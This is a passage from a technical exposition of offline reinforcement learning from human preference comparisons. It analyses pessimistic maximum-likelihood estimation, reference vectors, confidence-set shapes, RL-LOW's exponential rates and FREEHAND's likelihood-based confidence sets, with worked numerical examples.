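This is the estimated value minus a penalty, like the average minus a margin for a slot machine. The penalty is large when the policy's average features differ from $v$ in directions that labellers rarely compared. In the earlier example, 9,900 pairs differ in the first feature and 100 in the second. The penalty there is about $R$ for a policy one unit away from $v$ in the first feature, and about $10R$ for a policy one unit away in the second.

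The confidence set also requires $\|\theta\|\le B$, which the closed form ignores. Minimizing over a larger set cannot raise the minimum, so $\hat J$ is still a valid lower bound, though sometimes lower than necessary. Ignoring the norm bound matters most for features about which the comparisons give no information. With the choice of $\lambda$ that balances the two terms of the radius, the penalty for one unit of such a feature is $\sqrt2\,CB$. If $C=3$, this is $4.2B$, but the rewards that two weight vectors of norm at most $B$ give to that unit can differ by at most $2B$.

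The penalty applies to the policy's average features, so uncertainty can cancel between prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and a policy's response is one unit above the reference in some uncertain feature on the first prompt and one unit below it on the second. The average difference is zero, so the feature's unknown weight has no effect on the policy's overall value, and the policy receives no penalty for it. Jin and colleagues' rule for linear rewards instead penalizes each response to each prompt separately, so it would penalize this policy on both prompts.

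*Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) compares these two kinds of penalty when the data contain rewards. The published bound for separate penalties is larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$, and it averages the norms over prompts instead of taking the norm of the average, which can make it larger still but never smaller. But it holds for every distribution of prompts at once. The averaged penalty relies on knowing the distribution, and in the example above the cancellation fails if the first prompt becomes more common after deployment. Separate penalties also let a developer choose the response to each prompt independently, whereas the averaged penalty makes the choices depend on one another, so the maximization in step 3 is harder to compute.

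### The reference vector

Zhu and colleagues explain the purpose of $v$ with one prompt and two responses, whose features are $\phi(y_0)=(1,1)$ and $\phi(y_1)=(1,0)$. Every comparison of the two measures only the second feature, so

$$\Sigma_{\mathcal D}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $v=0$ and $\lambda=0.0001$, the norm $\|u\|_{M^{-1}}$ is 100.005 for $y_0$ and 100 for $y_1$, and both grow without limit as $\lambda$ shrinks. The suboptimality bound grows with them, even when the data show very clearly which response is better. Both penalties are large because neither response's absolute reward is known, but they differ by only $0.005R$, so the rule behaves almost exactly like the greedy one.

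Setting $v=\phi(y_1)$ cancels the first feature, which $y_0$ and $y_1$ share. The norm is then 0 for $y_1$ and about 1 for $y_0$, so the rule picks $y_0$ only if its estimated reward exceeds that of $y_1$ by more than $R$.

Subtracting a constant vector $v$ can change the pessimistic policy, because the penalty depends on $v$. Zhu and colleagues remark that the subtraction leaves the resulting policy unchanged, but this is true only of the greedy policy. With $v=\phi(y_0)$, the rule in the example would pick $y_1$ only if its estimated lead exceeded $R$. So when the data can't distinguish the two responses, the rule picks whichever one is the reference.

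Their guarantee holds for any $v$, including the average features of a reference policy, such as the language model before training. With that choice, features of the prompt alone, such as its length, cancel out of $u_\pi$ for every policy. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting $v$ to the feature vector that appears most often in the data, so that the data cover differences from it well.

### Why only the target policy needs coverage

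Theorem 3.2 of Zhu and colleagues states that for any $\lambda>0$ and any $v$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)\;\le\;2R\,\|u_{\pi^\star}\|_{M^{-1}},$$

where $R$ is the radius from Lemma 3.1. (The theorem as printed absorbs the factor of 2 into the constant $C$ in that radius.) The norm measures how well the comparisons cover the difference between the best policy and the reference. Zhu and colleagues treat it as a form of single-policy concentrability.

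To prove the theorem, split the suboptimality into three differences:

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\pi^\star)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle difference is at most zero because $\hat\pi$ has the highest lower bound. The last one is also at most zero whenever the confidence set contains $\theta^\star$, since then the worst case for $\hat\pi$ is no better than the truth. What remains is the gap between the true value of $\pi^\star$ and its own lower bound:

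$$J(\pi^\star)-\hat J(\pi^\star)=\langle\theta^\star-\hat\theta,u_{\pi^\star}\rangle+R\,\|u_{\pi^\star}\|_{M^{-1}}\;\le\;2R\,\|u_{\pi^\star}\|_{M^{-1}}.$$

The learned policy's features do not appear in this bound, just as the chosen arm's margin dropped out for slot machines. For the greedy policy, the last difference becomes $\langle\hat\theta-\theta^\star,u_{\hat\pi}\rangle$, the amount by which $\hat\theta$ overestimates that policy, and this term stays in the bound.

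As with slot machines, the target policy need not be optimal. If the data cover the best policy badly but a slightly worse one well, the bound for the slightly worse policy is the useful one.

With the balancing choice of $\lambda$, the bound falls like $1/\sqrt n$ as long as $\|u_{\pi^\star}\|_{M^{-1}}$ stays bounded. If $\pi^\star$ differs from the reference in a direction that the comparisons give no information about, this norm grows like $\sqrt n$ and cancels the improvement in $R$, so more comparisons of the same kind don't improve the bound.

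### A case where the greedy policy keeps failing

Theorem 3.9 gives a problem in which the greedy policy's expected loss stays above 0.1 however large $n$ is, while pessimistic MLE loses at most a constant times $\log(1/\delta)/\sqrt n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The problem has one prompt and four actions, with true weights $\theta^\star=(-1,\,0.1,\,0.9)$. Labellers compare actions 1 and 2 in $n-1$ of the $n$ comparisons, and actions 2 and 3 in the remaining one. The third feature is zero for every action and serves only to let the weights sum to zero.

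Actions 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so the many comparisons between them estimate $\theta_2$. Only one comparison, between actions 2 and 3, gives information about $\theta_1$. Action 3 has a reward 1 higher than action 2, but the labeller prefers action 2 with probability $\sigma(-1)\approx0.27$. When that happens, the likelihood keeps rising with $\theta_1$, and the estimate stops at about 1.36 only because of the constraint $\|\theta\|\le B$, with $B=2$. The greedy policy then picks action 1 and loses 1 in reward.

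This example uses the LCB rule with $v=0$, negligible $\lambda$ and an illustrative radius of $R=3/\sqrt n$. The table shows the results when the single label is misleading and $\hat\theta_2$ equals its true value.

| Action | Features | True reward | Estimated reward | Lower bound, $n=400$ | Lower bound, $n=2{,}500$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.54 | −1.54 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.64 | −1.64 |
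| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.04 |

At $n=400$ the rule picks action 3 and loses 0.1. At $n=2{,}500$ it picks action 4, which is the best. Actions 1 and 2 pay a penalty of about 3 at both sizes, because the covariance in the first direction is $1/n$ and its inverse square root cancels the shrinking radius. The margin on action 4 does shrink, from 0.15 to 0.06. (The estimate $\hat\theta_2$ has a standard error of about 0.04 at $n=2{,}500$, so the rule still picks action 3 roughly one time in six, at a cost of 0.1.)

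The greedy policy fails here because the data include only one comparison along one direction. Another million comparisons of actions 1 and 2 would give a precise estimate of $\theta_2$ but would not change the 27% chance that $\hat\theta_1$ is misleading.

The radius in this example is much smaller than the theory justifies. With $C=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, Lemma 3.1 gives a radius of about $706/\sqrt n$, and the LCB rule would keep choosing action 3 until $n$ reached roughly 50 million. The loss from this is small, because action 3 is only 0.1 worse than the best action.

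The theorem is stated for every $n$ above 1, but its proof covers only $n$ above 500, where at least half of all datasets give $\hat\theta_2$ below 0.5. The claim seems right for smaller $n$ too. The estimated reward of action 1 exceeds that of action 4 by exactly $\hat\theta_1$, and that of action 2 exceeds that of action 3 by the same amount, so the greedy policy picks action 1 or 2 whenever $\hat\theta_1$ is positive. A misleading label makes $\hat\theta_1$ positive unless the other labels are so lopsided that the norm limit forces a trade-off between the two weights. This exception occurs in at most about 2% of datasets, so the expected loss is at least 0.26 for every $n$ above 1.

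Zhu and colleagues simulated this problem with $n$ from 10 to 500, sizes the proof does not cover, and ran 100 repetitions at each size. The loss of pessimistic MLE fell towards zero, but the greedy policy did not improve, even though the estimate converged in the covariance-weighted norm. This is possible because the norm divides an error in $\theta_1$ by $\sqrt n$. At $n=500$, an error of 2.4 counts as only about 0.1 in the norm but is still large enough to make the greedy policy pick the wrong action.

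Whether pessimism succeeds in this example depends on the reference $v$. The choice $v=0$ happens to equal the features of action 3. The rule of thumb would instead set $v$ to the features of action 2, which appears in all $n$ comparisons. With the same radius, actions 3 and 4 then both receive the penalty of about 3, which is larger than any estimated lead they could have within the norm limit. The LCB rule picks action 2 at $n=400$ and action 1 at $n=2{,}500$, losing 1 or more whatever the single label was. The greedy policy makes this mistake only 27% of the time.

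Theorem 3.2 still holds, because the norm for action 4 relative to action 2 is about $\sqrt n$ and the bound never becomes small. The comparisons split the actions into two groups, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, linked by a single label. Pessimistic MLE ignores that label and chooses from the group that contains the reference. It does well if the best action is in that group, but the data can't establish whether it is. A developer who knows that the starting model's responses are acceptable would do better to use those responses as the reference than to count which features occur most often.

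### A matching lower bound

Theorem 3.10 shows that no algorithm can improve much on the guarantee for all problems at once. Take the family of problems with

$$\big\|\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi^\star(x))]\big\|_2\le\Lambda.$$

For $d>6$, $\Lambda\ge2$ and $n$ at least a constant times $d\Lambda^2$, there are features for which every algorithm has a suboptimality of at least

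$$c\,\Lambda\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

on some problem in the family, where $c$ is a universal constant. The upper bound of Theorem 3.2 has the same dependence on $\Lambda$, $d$ and $n$ when $v=0$.

The hard problems have $d/3$ equally likely prompts and three actions for each. Action 3 has zero features, and actions 1 and 2 each have their own indicator feature. Action 1 is either better or worse than action 2 by $\Delta$, independently for each prompt. Labellers mostly compare action 2 with action 3, and only a share $2/\Lambda^2$ of the comparisons involve action 1. Each prompt therefore gets about $6n/(d\Lambda^2)$ comparisons that help decide whether action 1 is better. That is too few to reliably detect a difference much smaller than $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, and the proof sets $\Delta$ at this scale. An algorithm then gets a constant fraction of the prompts wrong and loses $\Delta$ on each.

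The proof has a small gap in its conditions. It checks that the weights stay within the norm limit only for $\Delta$ below $1/(6d)$, which requires $n$ above $12d^3\Lambda^2$, far more than the theorem states. (Zhu and colleagues thank Kihui Lee for finding mistakes in an earlier version of this proof.)

The lower bound also does not establish any dependence on $\kappa$, because the rewards in the hard problems are all small and $\kappa$ is a modest constant there. When rewards are large, the upper bound includes a factor of $\kappa$ that the lower bound lacks, and pessimistic MLE may be far from optimal.

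### Other shapes of confidence set

An ellipsoid is not the only set that can contain the true weights with high probability. Li and colleagues study a family of alternatives for data with observed rewards, where $\hat\theta$ is the least-squares estimate and the covariance uses the features themselves instead of their differences. For a number $p\ge1$, their set is

$$\Theta_p=\Big\{\theta:\ \big\|\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{1/2}(\theta-\hat\theta)\big\|_p\le\tfrac12\,d^{1/p}\sqrt{8\log(d/\delta)/n}\Big\},$$

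where the $\ell_p$ norm of a vector is the $p$-th root of the sum of its entries' absolute values to the power $p$, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute entry. With $p=2$ the set is an ellipsoid. With $p=\infty$ it is a box in the rescaled coordinates $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{1/2}\theta$. The same three-term split gives, for the policy with the best worst case over $\Theta_p$,

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}\;\le\;d^{1/p}\sqrt{\frac{8\log(d/\delta)}{n}}\;\Big\|\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi^\star(x))]\Big\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

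The box gives the best of these bounds. Let $w$ be the vector inside the norm. The ellipsoid's bound contains $\sqrt d\,\|w\|_2$, while the box's contains $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute entries, which is never larger than $\sqrt d\,\|w\|_2$. With 100 features, the two bounds are equal if all entries of $w$ are equal, but the box's is ten times smaller if only one entry is nonzero. The ellipsoid has to be wide enough to cover the combined error in all 100 directions, so it also allows an error of that size in any one direction. The box limits each coordinate separately, but its corners extend far from the center and allow many coordinates to be wrong together.

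For each $q$, Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound over the problems with $\|w\|_q\le\Lambda$. The box rule, which they call PUNC (pessimism via uniform norm confidence), is the only member of the family that matches all of these lower bounds up to a factor logarithmic in $d$. For any finite $p$, they construct a problem with only one difficult direction on which, with probability at least 1/4, the $\ell_p$ rule's loss exceeds PUNC's bound by a factor of order $d^{1/p}$, ignoring logarithms. In simulations with 100 features, the ellipsoid rule also did not benefit from the easier problems.

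If every prompt-response pair has its own indicator feature, PUNC is the LCB rule of Rashidinejad and colleagues, with a separate margin for each pair. The new analysis also gives that rule a finer guarantee. Single-policy concentrability depends only on the pair with the largest ratio, so one rare pair can make it large. Suppose there are 100 equally likely prompts. The best response to the first makes up a millionth of the data, and the best response to each of the others makes up 1%. The largest ratio is 10,000, which, ignoring logarithms, gives a bound of order $1{,}000/\sqrt n$. The bound based on $\|w\|_1$ is only of order $20/\sqrt n$, again ignoring logarithms, because the first prompt comes up only 1% of the time.

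However, the box's advantage depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the features and weights together leaves every reward unchanged but can change $\|w\|_1$ by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$. Only the ellipsoid in this family is unaffected by rotation. For a linear reward, no set of axes for a network's last-layer features is special, so there is no guarantee that a target policy will align with the axes the network happens to use. Li and colleagues suggest first learning a good rotation from the data, but leave this to future work.

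Their results don't cover comparisons, but a similar box seems possible for them. Jun and colleagues bound the error in any single direction fixed in advance, without a factor of $\sqrt d$. Applying their bound to $d$ directions, with $\delta/d$ in place of $\delta$, would give a box whose width grows with $\sqrt{\log d}$. The dataset would still have to be large enough for their bound to hold.

### Exponentially falling regret without a penalty

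All the bounds so far shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. Chen and Tan (2026), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that the expected suboptimality, which they call simple regret, can fall exponentially in $n$ on any fixed problem that satisfies a coverage condition. Their algorithm, RL-LOW (reinforcement learning with locally optimal weights), does not penalize uncertainty.

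RL-LOW starts from the win rate of each compared pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pair's reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that one response wins, so the observed win rate gives an estimate of the gap. If one response won every time, the estimate would be infinite, and RL-LOW therefore clips the win rates to the range that the known limit on rewards allows. To estimate the gap between two responses that nobody compared directly, it writes their feature difference as a weighted sum of compared feature differences and adds up the estimated gaps with the same weights. For example, the gap between A and C can be the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Usually many such sums exist, and RL-LOW picks the one with the smallest

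$$\sum_{\text{pairs}}\frac{(\text{weight})^2}{\text{share of the comparisons}},$$

which stands in for the variance of the estimate. Finally it gives each prompt the response with the highest estimated reward.

Once the weights are optimal, this sum equals $\gamma=\|\phi(x,y)-\phi(x,y^\star)\|^2_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1}}$ for the gap between a response $y$ and the best response $y^\star$. It is the square of the norm in the pessimist's penalty, with $v$ equal to the best response's features. (If $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ is not invertible, the inverse applies within the span of the compared differences.) Chen and Tan define the hardness of a problem as

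$$H=\max_{x,\;y\ne y^\star}\frac{\gamma(x,y)}{\Delta(x,y)^2},$$

where $\Delta(x,y)$ is the amount by which $y$ falls short of the best response. A problem is hard if some inferior response is nearly as good as the best one, or if the data barely inform the difference between them. For all sufficiently large $n$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{SubOpt}]\;\le\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{n}{C_{\mathrm{up}}H}\Big).$$

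RL-LOW picks $y$ over $y^\star$ only if its estimate of their gap is wrong by at least $\Delta$, and the probability of an error that large falls exponentially in $n\Delta^2/\gamma$.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 3.10, where the hard problem changes with the sample size. Its gap $\Delta$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so $n/H$ never grows. Chen and Tan fix the problem and then let $n$ grow. Their theorem describes the stage when there are enough data to tell the best response from the runner-up, while the worst-case bound describes the stage before that.

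Chen and Tan also prove a problem-dependent lower bound for problems in which one inferior response is at least four times as hard to rule out as any other. For each such problem, there is a second problem with hardness between $H$ and $8H$ in which that response is the best. For large enough $n$, any algorithm's expected losses on the two problems sum to at least $\exp(-n/(C_{\mathrm{lo}}H))$. The exponential rate in $n/H$ is therefore the best possible up to the constants. Both constants depend on the limit on rewards, and they matter in practice because they multiply the number of comparisons needed.

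RL-LOW does not need pessimism because Chen and Tan assume broad coverage. Every feature difference between two responses to the same prompt must be a linear combination of the feature differences between response pairs compared in the data. If this condition fails, there are two reward functions that give the labels the same distribution but have different best responses to some prompt, and no algorithm can bring its loss to zero under both. This includes pessimistic MLE, but Theorem 3.2 still bounds its loss relative to policies that the data cover. The hardness $H$ is also a maximum over all inferior responses, so one badly covered response, however poor, is enough to slow RL-LOW down.

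The four-action example meets the coverage condition, but only a fraction $1/n$ of the comparisons inform $\theta_1$, so the hardness equals $n$ for $n$ above 100. The exponent then stays constant, and the bound doesn't fall as $n$ grows. When the single label that informs $\theta_1$ is misleading, RL-LOW clips the 100% win rate, obtains a positive estimate of $\theta_1$ and picks action 1 or 2, as the greedy policy does.

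Chen and Tan explain why they do not derive an exponential rate for pessimistic MLE. Its guarantee fails with probability $\delta$, so an exponentially small expected loss would need an exponentially small $\delta$, and choosing the right one requires knowing $H$. This obstacle looks avoidable. Changing $\delta$ changes the radius but not the estimate $\hat\theta$, so Lemma 3.1 bounds the error of the same $\hat\theta$ for every $\delta$. With $\delta$ fixed, the penalties shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ while the gaps between responses stay the same. Once the penalties can offset no more than half of any gap, pessimistic MLE picks a wrong response only if $\hat\theta$ gives an estimate of some gap that is off by at least half the gap's size. The probability of such an error falls exponentially in $n/H$. By a similar argument, the greedy policy based on $\hat\theta$ also has an exponential rate.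 Lemma 3.1 introduces a factor of $\kappa^2$ into the constants, so a sharper analysis would give better ones.

*On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) already combines gaps with partial coverage for observed rewards. Its bound decreases as $1/(\Delta_{\min}K)$, where $K$ is the number of recorded episodes and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap, and it requires the data to cover only the optimal policy. This rate is faster than $1/\sqrt K$ but much slower than exponential.

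Chen and Tan compared RL-LOW with pessimistic MLE in a simulation with two prompts, ten responses to each and five features. Each response was worse than the one before it by 0.05. The comparisons were spread evenly over all 90 pairs, and each experiment ran 200 times. Pessimistic MLE had the smaller loss when $n$ was small, but RL-LOW did better above about $n=150$, when each pair had been compared only about twice.

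Pessimism helps least when the data covers every pair evenly, as it does here, so it is notable that pessimistic MLE won at all. The set-up may also have put it at a disadvantage. Pessimistic MLE requires weights that sum to zero, so Chen and Tan added a sixth feature that is always zero and gave it a weight of −5. This raises the norm of the true weights from 2.2 to 5.5 without changing any reward. If they computed the radius from the lemma's formula, which grows exponentially with the limit on that norm, the penalties were far larger than the problem required.

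## Confidence sets for general reward classes

The ellipsoid and the closed-form penalty both rely on a reward that is linear in $\theta$, where each comparison constrains the weights along one fixed direction, the feature difference $z_i$. When developers train the whole network, that direction is the gradient of the reward gap with respect to the weights, which changes as the weights change.

### Where the linear argument breaks

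Write $g_i(\theta)=r_\theta(x_i,y_{i,1})-r_\theta(x_i,y_{i,0})$ for the reward gap in comparison $i$. The loss now has the second-derivative matrix

$$\nabla^2\ell(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\sigma'(g_i)\,\nabla g_i\nabla g_i^\top-\big(o_i-\sigma(g_i)\big)\nabla^2g_i\Big].$$

The second term is zero for linear rewards. For other rewards it can be negative, so the loss may not be convex, and the step that bounded the error using the curvature no longer works.

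In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues extend Lemma 3.1 to smooth nonlinear rewards. They assume that every reward has absolute value at most $\alpha_0$, that its gradient in $\theta$ has norm at most $\alpha_1$, and that its second-derivative matrix has norm at most $\alpha_2$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{\kappa^2(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}+\big(\lambda+\kappa\alpha_2+\alpha_1\alpha_2B\big)B^2}.$$

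For a linear reward, $\alpha_2=0$ and the bound reduces to Lemma 3.1. For any other reward, the terms containing $\alpha_2$ do not depend on $n$. With $\alpha_0=\alpha_1=B=1$, 100 weights, $\delta=0.05$ and a slight curvature of $\alpha_2=0.01$, these terms add up to 0.105, and the noise term falls to that level at about 89,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data can shrink the bound by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$.

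The bound also doesn't provide a usable confidence set, because its matrix $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ contains gradients at the true weights, which the learner doesn't know. Even with a valid ellipsoid of weights, the learner would have to minimize a nonlinear function over the ellipsoid to find a policy's lowest value, and this minimum has no closed form.

Zhu and colleagues leave open how to make the error vanish. Smoothness alone is not enough, as the reward $r_\theta(x,y)=\sum_j\theta_j^2\phi_j(x,y)$ shows. Here $\theta^\star$ and $-\theta^\star$ give every response the same reward, so they cannot be distinguished from any number of comparisons. If the fit returns $-\theta^\star$, its error in the covariance-weighted norm is four times the root-mean-square reward gap in the data, even though the fitted reward is exactly right. Neural networks have the same ambiguity, since swapping two hidden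 units changes the weights without changing the output.

Measuring errors in the predicted preferences avoids this problem. Zhu and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities. The true reward therefore minimizes the loss whether or not the reward is linear.

### Keeping every reward that fits well

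*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* builds a confidence set directly from the likelihood. Its algorithm, FREEHAND, covers tasks with many steps, but the case of a single response to a prompt shows how it works. Let $\mathcal G$ be the class of reward functions under consideration, such as all functions a given network can represent. Let $P_r(o_i)$ be the probability of $o_i$, the label of comparison $i$, under reward $r$, and let $\mathcal L(r)=\sum_i\log P_r(o_i)$ be the log-likelihood. FREEHAND has three steps.

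1. Find the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat r$ in $\mathcal G$.
2. Keep every reward whose log-likelihood is within a slack $\zeta$ of the maximum:
$$\mathcal R=\{r\in\mathcal G:\ \mathcal L(r)\ge\mathcal L(\hat r)-\zeta\}.$$
3. Return the policy with the best worst case relative to a reference distribution $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of responses:
$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal R}V_r(\pi),\qquad V_r(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb E_{x,\,y\sim\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y)].$$

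The reference distribution plays the role of the vector $v$ in pessimistic MLE. Step 3 is computationally hard in general.

With $\zeta=3$, the confidence set excludes a reward only if the observed labels are more than $e^3\approx20$ times as probable under $\hat r$ as under that reward. Suppose labellers compared two responses 100 times and preferred the first in 70 cases. Considering only this pair, the estimated reward gap is 0.85, and the set contains gaps from 0.33 to 1.40. If labellers compared the pair only once and preferred the first response, and gaps are limited to between −5 and 5, the set contains every gap from −2.96 to 5. The set adapts to the amount of data without using a covariance matrix, and it need not be symmetric around the estimate.

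### From likelihood to suboptimality

The proof first shows that the true reward $r^\star$ is in the set. Suppose for now that $\mathcal G$ is finite. For any fixed $r$, the ratio of the likelihood of the labels under $r$ to their likelihood under $r^\star$ has mean 1, because

$$\sum_{o}P_{r^\star}(o)\,\frac{P_r(o)}{P_{r^\star}(o)}=\sum_oP_r(o)=1$$

for each comparison, and the labels are independent. By Markov's inequality, the ratio exceeds $2|\mathcal G|/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/(2|\mathcal G|)$. Adding up over the class, the chance that any reward beats the truth by this much is at most $\delta/2$. A slack of $\zeta=\log(2|\mathcal G|/\delta)$ therefore keeps $r^\star$ in the set with probability at least $1-\delta/2$.

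Next, the proof shows that every surviving reward predicts preferences well. The standard argument applies Markov's inequality again, this time to the square root of the likelihood ratio. The mean of this root falls further below 1 as the predictions of $r$ move away from the true probabilities, so a reward with wrong predictions steadily loses likelihood as comparisons accumulate. For a finite class, with probability at least $1-\delta$ for both steps together, every surviving reward satisfies

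$$\mathbb E\big[(p_r-p_{r^\star})^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{3\log(2|\mathcal G|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $p_r$ is the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first response, and the mean is over the distribution of compared pairs. With a million candidate rewards, 10,000 comparisons and $\delta=0.05$, the root-mean-square error is at most 7 percentage points.

The sigmoid's slope is at least $1/\kappa$ over the possible reward gaps, so an error in the gap is at most $\kappa$ times the resulting error in probability. If gaps never exceed 2, then $\kappa=9.5$ and the 7-point error in probability implies an error of at most 0.69 in the gap. If gaps can reach 5, then $\kappa=150$ and the bound is 10.9, which is larger than any possible error.

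The last step moves from the compared pairs to the target policy $\pi_{\mathrm{tar}}$. Write $e_r=r^\star-r$ for the error of a reward. The coverage coefficient is

$$C_r(\mathcal G,\pi_{\mathrm{tar}},\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal G}\frac{V_{r^\star}(\pi_{\mathrm{tar}})-V_r(\pi_{\mathrm{tar}})}{\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[(e_r(x,y_1)-e_r(x,y_0))^2\big]}}\right\},$$

where the expectation is over the compared pairs. (The subscript in $C_r$ is part of the name.) The numerator is the amount by which $r$ undervalues the target relative to the reference, and the denominator is the error of $r$ on the kind of pairs that labellers compared. The coefficient is small if a reward that seriously undervalues the target must also make large errors on the compared pairs.

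The three-way split from the linear case then applies unchanged. Since $\hat\pi$ has the best worst case and $r^\star$ is in the set, the suboptimality relative to the target is at most $V_{r^\star}(\pi_{\mathrm{tar}})-V_r(\pi_{\mathrm{tar}})$, where $r$ is the surviving reward that is worst for the target. This is at most $C_r$ times the error of $r$ on the compared pairs. The result is Theorem 1, which states that with probability at least $1-\delta$

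$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{tar}})-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{c\,C_r^2\,\kappa^2\log(\mathcal N(1/n)/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $J$ is the true expected reward, $c$ is a universal constant, and the bracketing number $\mathcal N(1/n)$ replaces $|\mathcal G|$ for infinite classes.

Theorem 1 assumes the two compared options are drawn independently, one from a distribution $\mu_0$ and the other from $\mu_1$. The same proof works for two responses to a shared prompt if the expectation is taken over the joint distribution of the pairs.

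If the target is the reference, then $C_r=0$ and the bound guarantees that $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as the reference. The paper therefore recommends $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}=\mu_1$, or $\mu_0$, so that the learned policy is no worse than a policy that supplied the data. This guarantee is weak if the responses in the data are poor, as in the earlier four-action example, where almost all the data consist of the two worst actions.

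### Back to linear rewards

For linear rewards the coefficient reduces to the norm in Theorem 3.2. Let $u$ be the difference between the average features of the target and those of the reference. A reward with weights $\theta$ undervalues the target by $\langle\theta^\star-\theta,u\rangle$, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality

$$\langle\theta^\star-\theta,u\rangle\;\le\;\|u\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1}}\,\|\theta^\star-\theta\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}}.$$

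The second factor is the root-mean-square error of the reward gaps over the dataset. The proof also allows the denominator of $C_r$ to use this sample average instead of the expectation, and then $C_r\le\|u\|_{\Sigma_{\mathcal D}^{-1}}$. The logarithm of the bracketing number is of order $d\log(LBn)$, so Theorem 1 gives the same guarantee as pessimistic MLE, except for an additional logarithm. With $LB=1$ and 100,000 comparisons, this logarithm is about 13, which makes the bound about 3.6 times as large, apart from constants.

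The guarantees nearly agree, but the radius of the ellipsoid contains $\kappa$ and the slack $\zeta$ of the likelihood set does not. Near the estimate, the log-likelihood of a linear reward falls by about half the squared distance from the estimate, measured in the norm weighted by the Fisher information, so the likelihood set gives lopsided comparisons less weight.

In the example with one feature, 20,000 pairs and a largest gap of 10, Lemma 3.1 allowed an error of more than 400 in that gap. For weights between −20 and 20 and $\delta=0.05$, the proof of Theorem 1 gives a slack of 17.6. If the observed preferences match their probabilities, the confidence set then contains only values of the largest gap from 8.7 to 11.3. The bound in Theorem 1 still multiplies the error by $\kappa$, which is about 485 million here because weights of up to 20 allow gaps of up to 20. On this problem the algorithm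 does far better than Theorem 1 guarantees, and a sharper analysis could probably remove much of the dependence on $\kappa$.

Another practical advantage of the slack is that its constant, unlike the $C$ in the ellipsoid's radius, follows from the proof, which holds for $\zeta=\log(2e\,\mathcal N(1/n)/\delta)$. The set also still contains the true reward if an optimizer stops short of the maximum likelihood, because this lowers the threshold in step 2 and so enlarges the set.

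### Counting an infinite class

An $\varepsilon$-bracket is a lower and an upper function whose total difference over the two possible labels is at most $\varepsilon$ for every pair of responses. It encloses a reward if the reward's preference probabilities lie between the two functions. The bracketing number $\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of brackets needed to enclose every reward in the class. The proof takes $\varepsilon=1/n$ and applies Markov's inequality to the upper functions. Their values over the two labels sum to at most $1+1/n$, so replacing an infinite class by finitely many brackets raises the bound on the mean likelihood ratio only from 1 to $(1+1/n)^n\le e$.

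For linear rewards, weight vectors within $\varepsilon/(2L)$ of each other give probabilities within $\varepsilon/4$. Covering the ball of allowed weights at this spacing takes at most $(1+4LB/\varepsilon)^d$ points, so

$$\log\mathcal N(1/n)\;\le\;d\log(1+4LBn).$$

The same count applies to a neural network if $d$ is the number of weights and $L$ bounds how fast the reward changes with them. Gao and colleagues' smallest proxy had 3 million weights and was trained on about 90,000 comparisons. Even with $LB=1$, which is generous for a deep network, the slack is about 38 million. If reward gaps never exceed 5, no reward's log-likelihood can be more than about 451,000 below the maximum, so the set contains every reward in the class. Excluding even the reward that rates all responses equally would take about 85 million comparisons.

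This reflects the method of counting more than the network, since Gao and colleagues' proxies learned from far fewer. Counts based on the size of the weights rather than their number can be much smaller for some networks. For nonlinear classes, *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* refers readers to Sara van de Geer's textbook *Empirical Processes in M-estimation* (2000) and gives no figure for neural networks.

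### Realizability and coverage

Theorem 1 also assumes realizability, meaning that $\mathcal G$ contains the true reward. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 500 words and dislike additional length beyond that, but every reward in $\mathcal G$ is linear in length. If all the compared answers are shorter than 500 words, soon every reward left in the confidence set increases with length. Even the lowest value these rewards give a 2,000-word answer is then high, so pessimism does not prevent the learner from choosing it. More data of the same kind would narrow the set without correcting the error.

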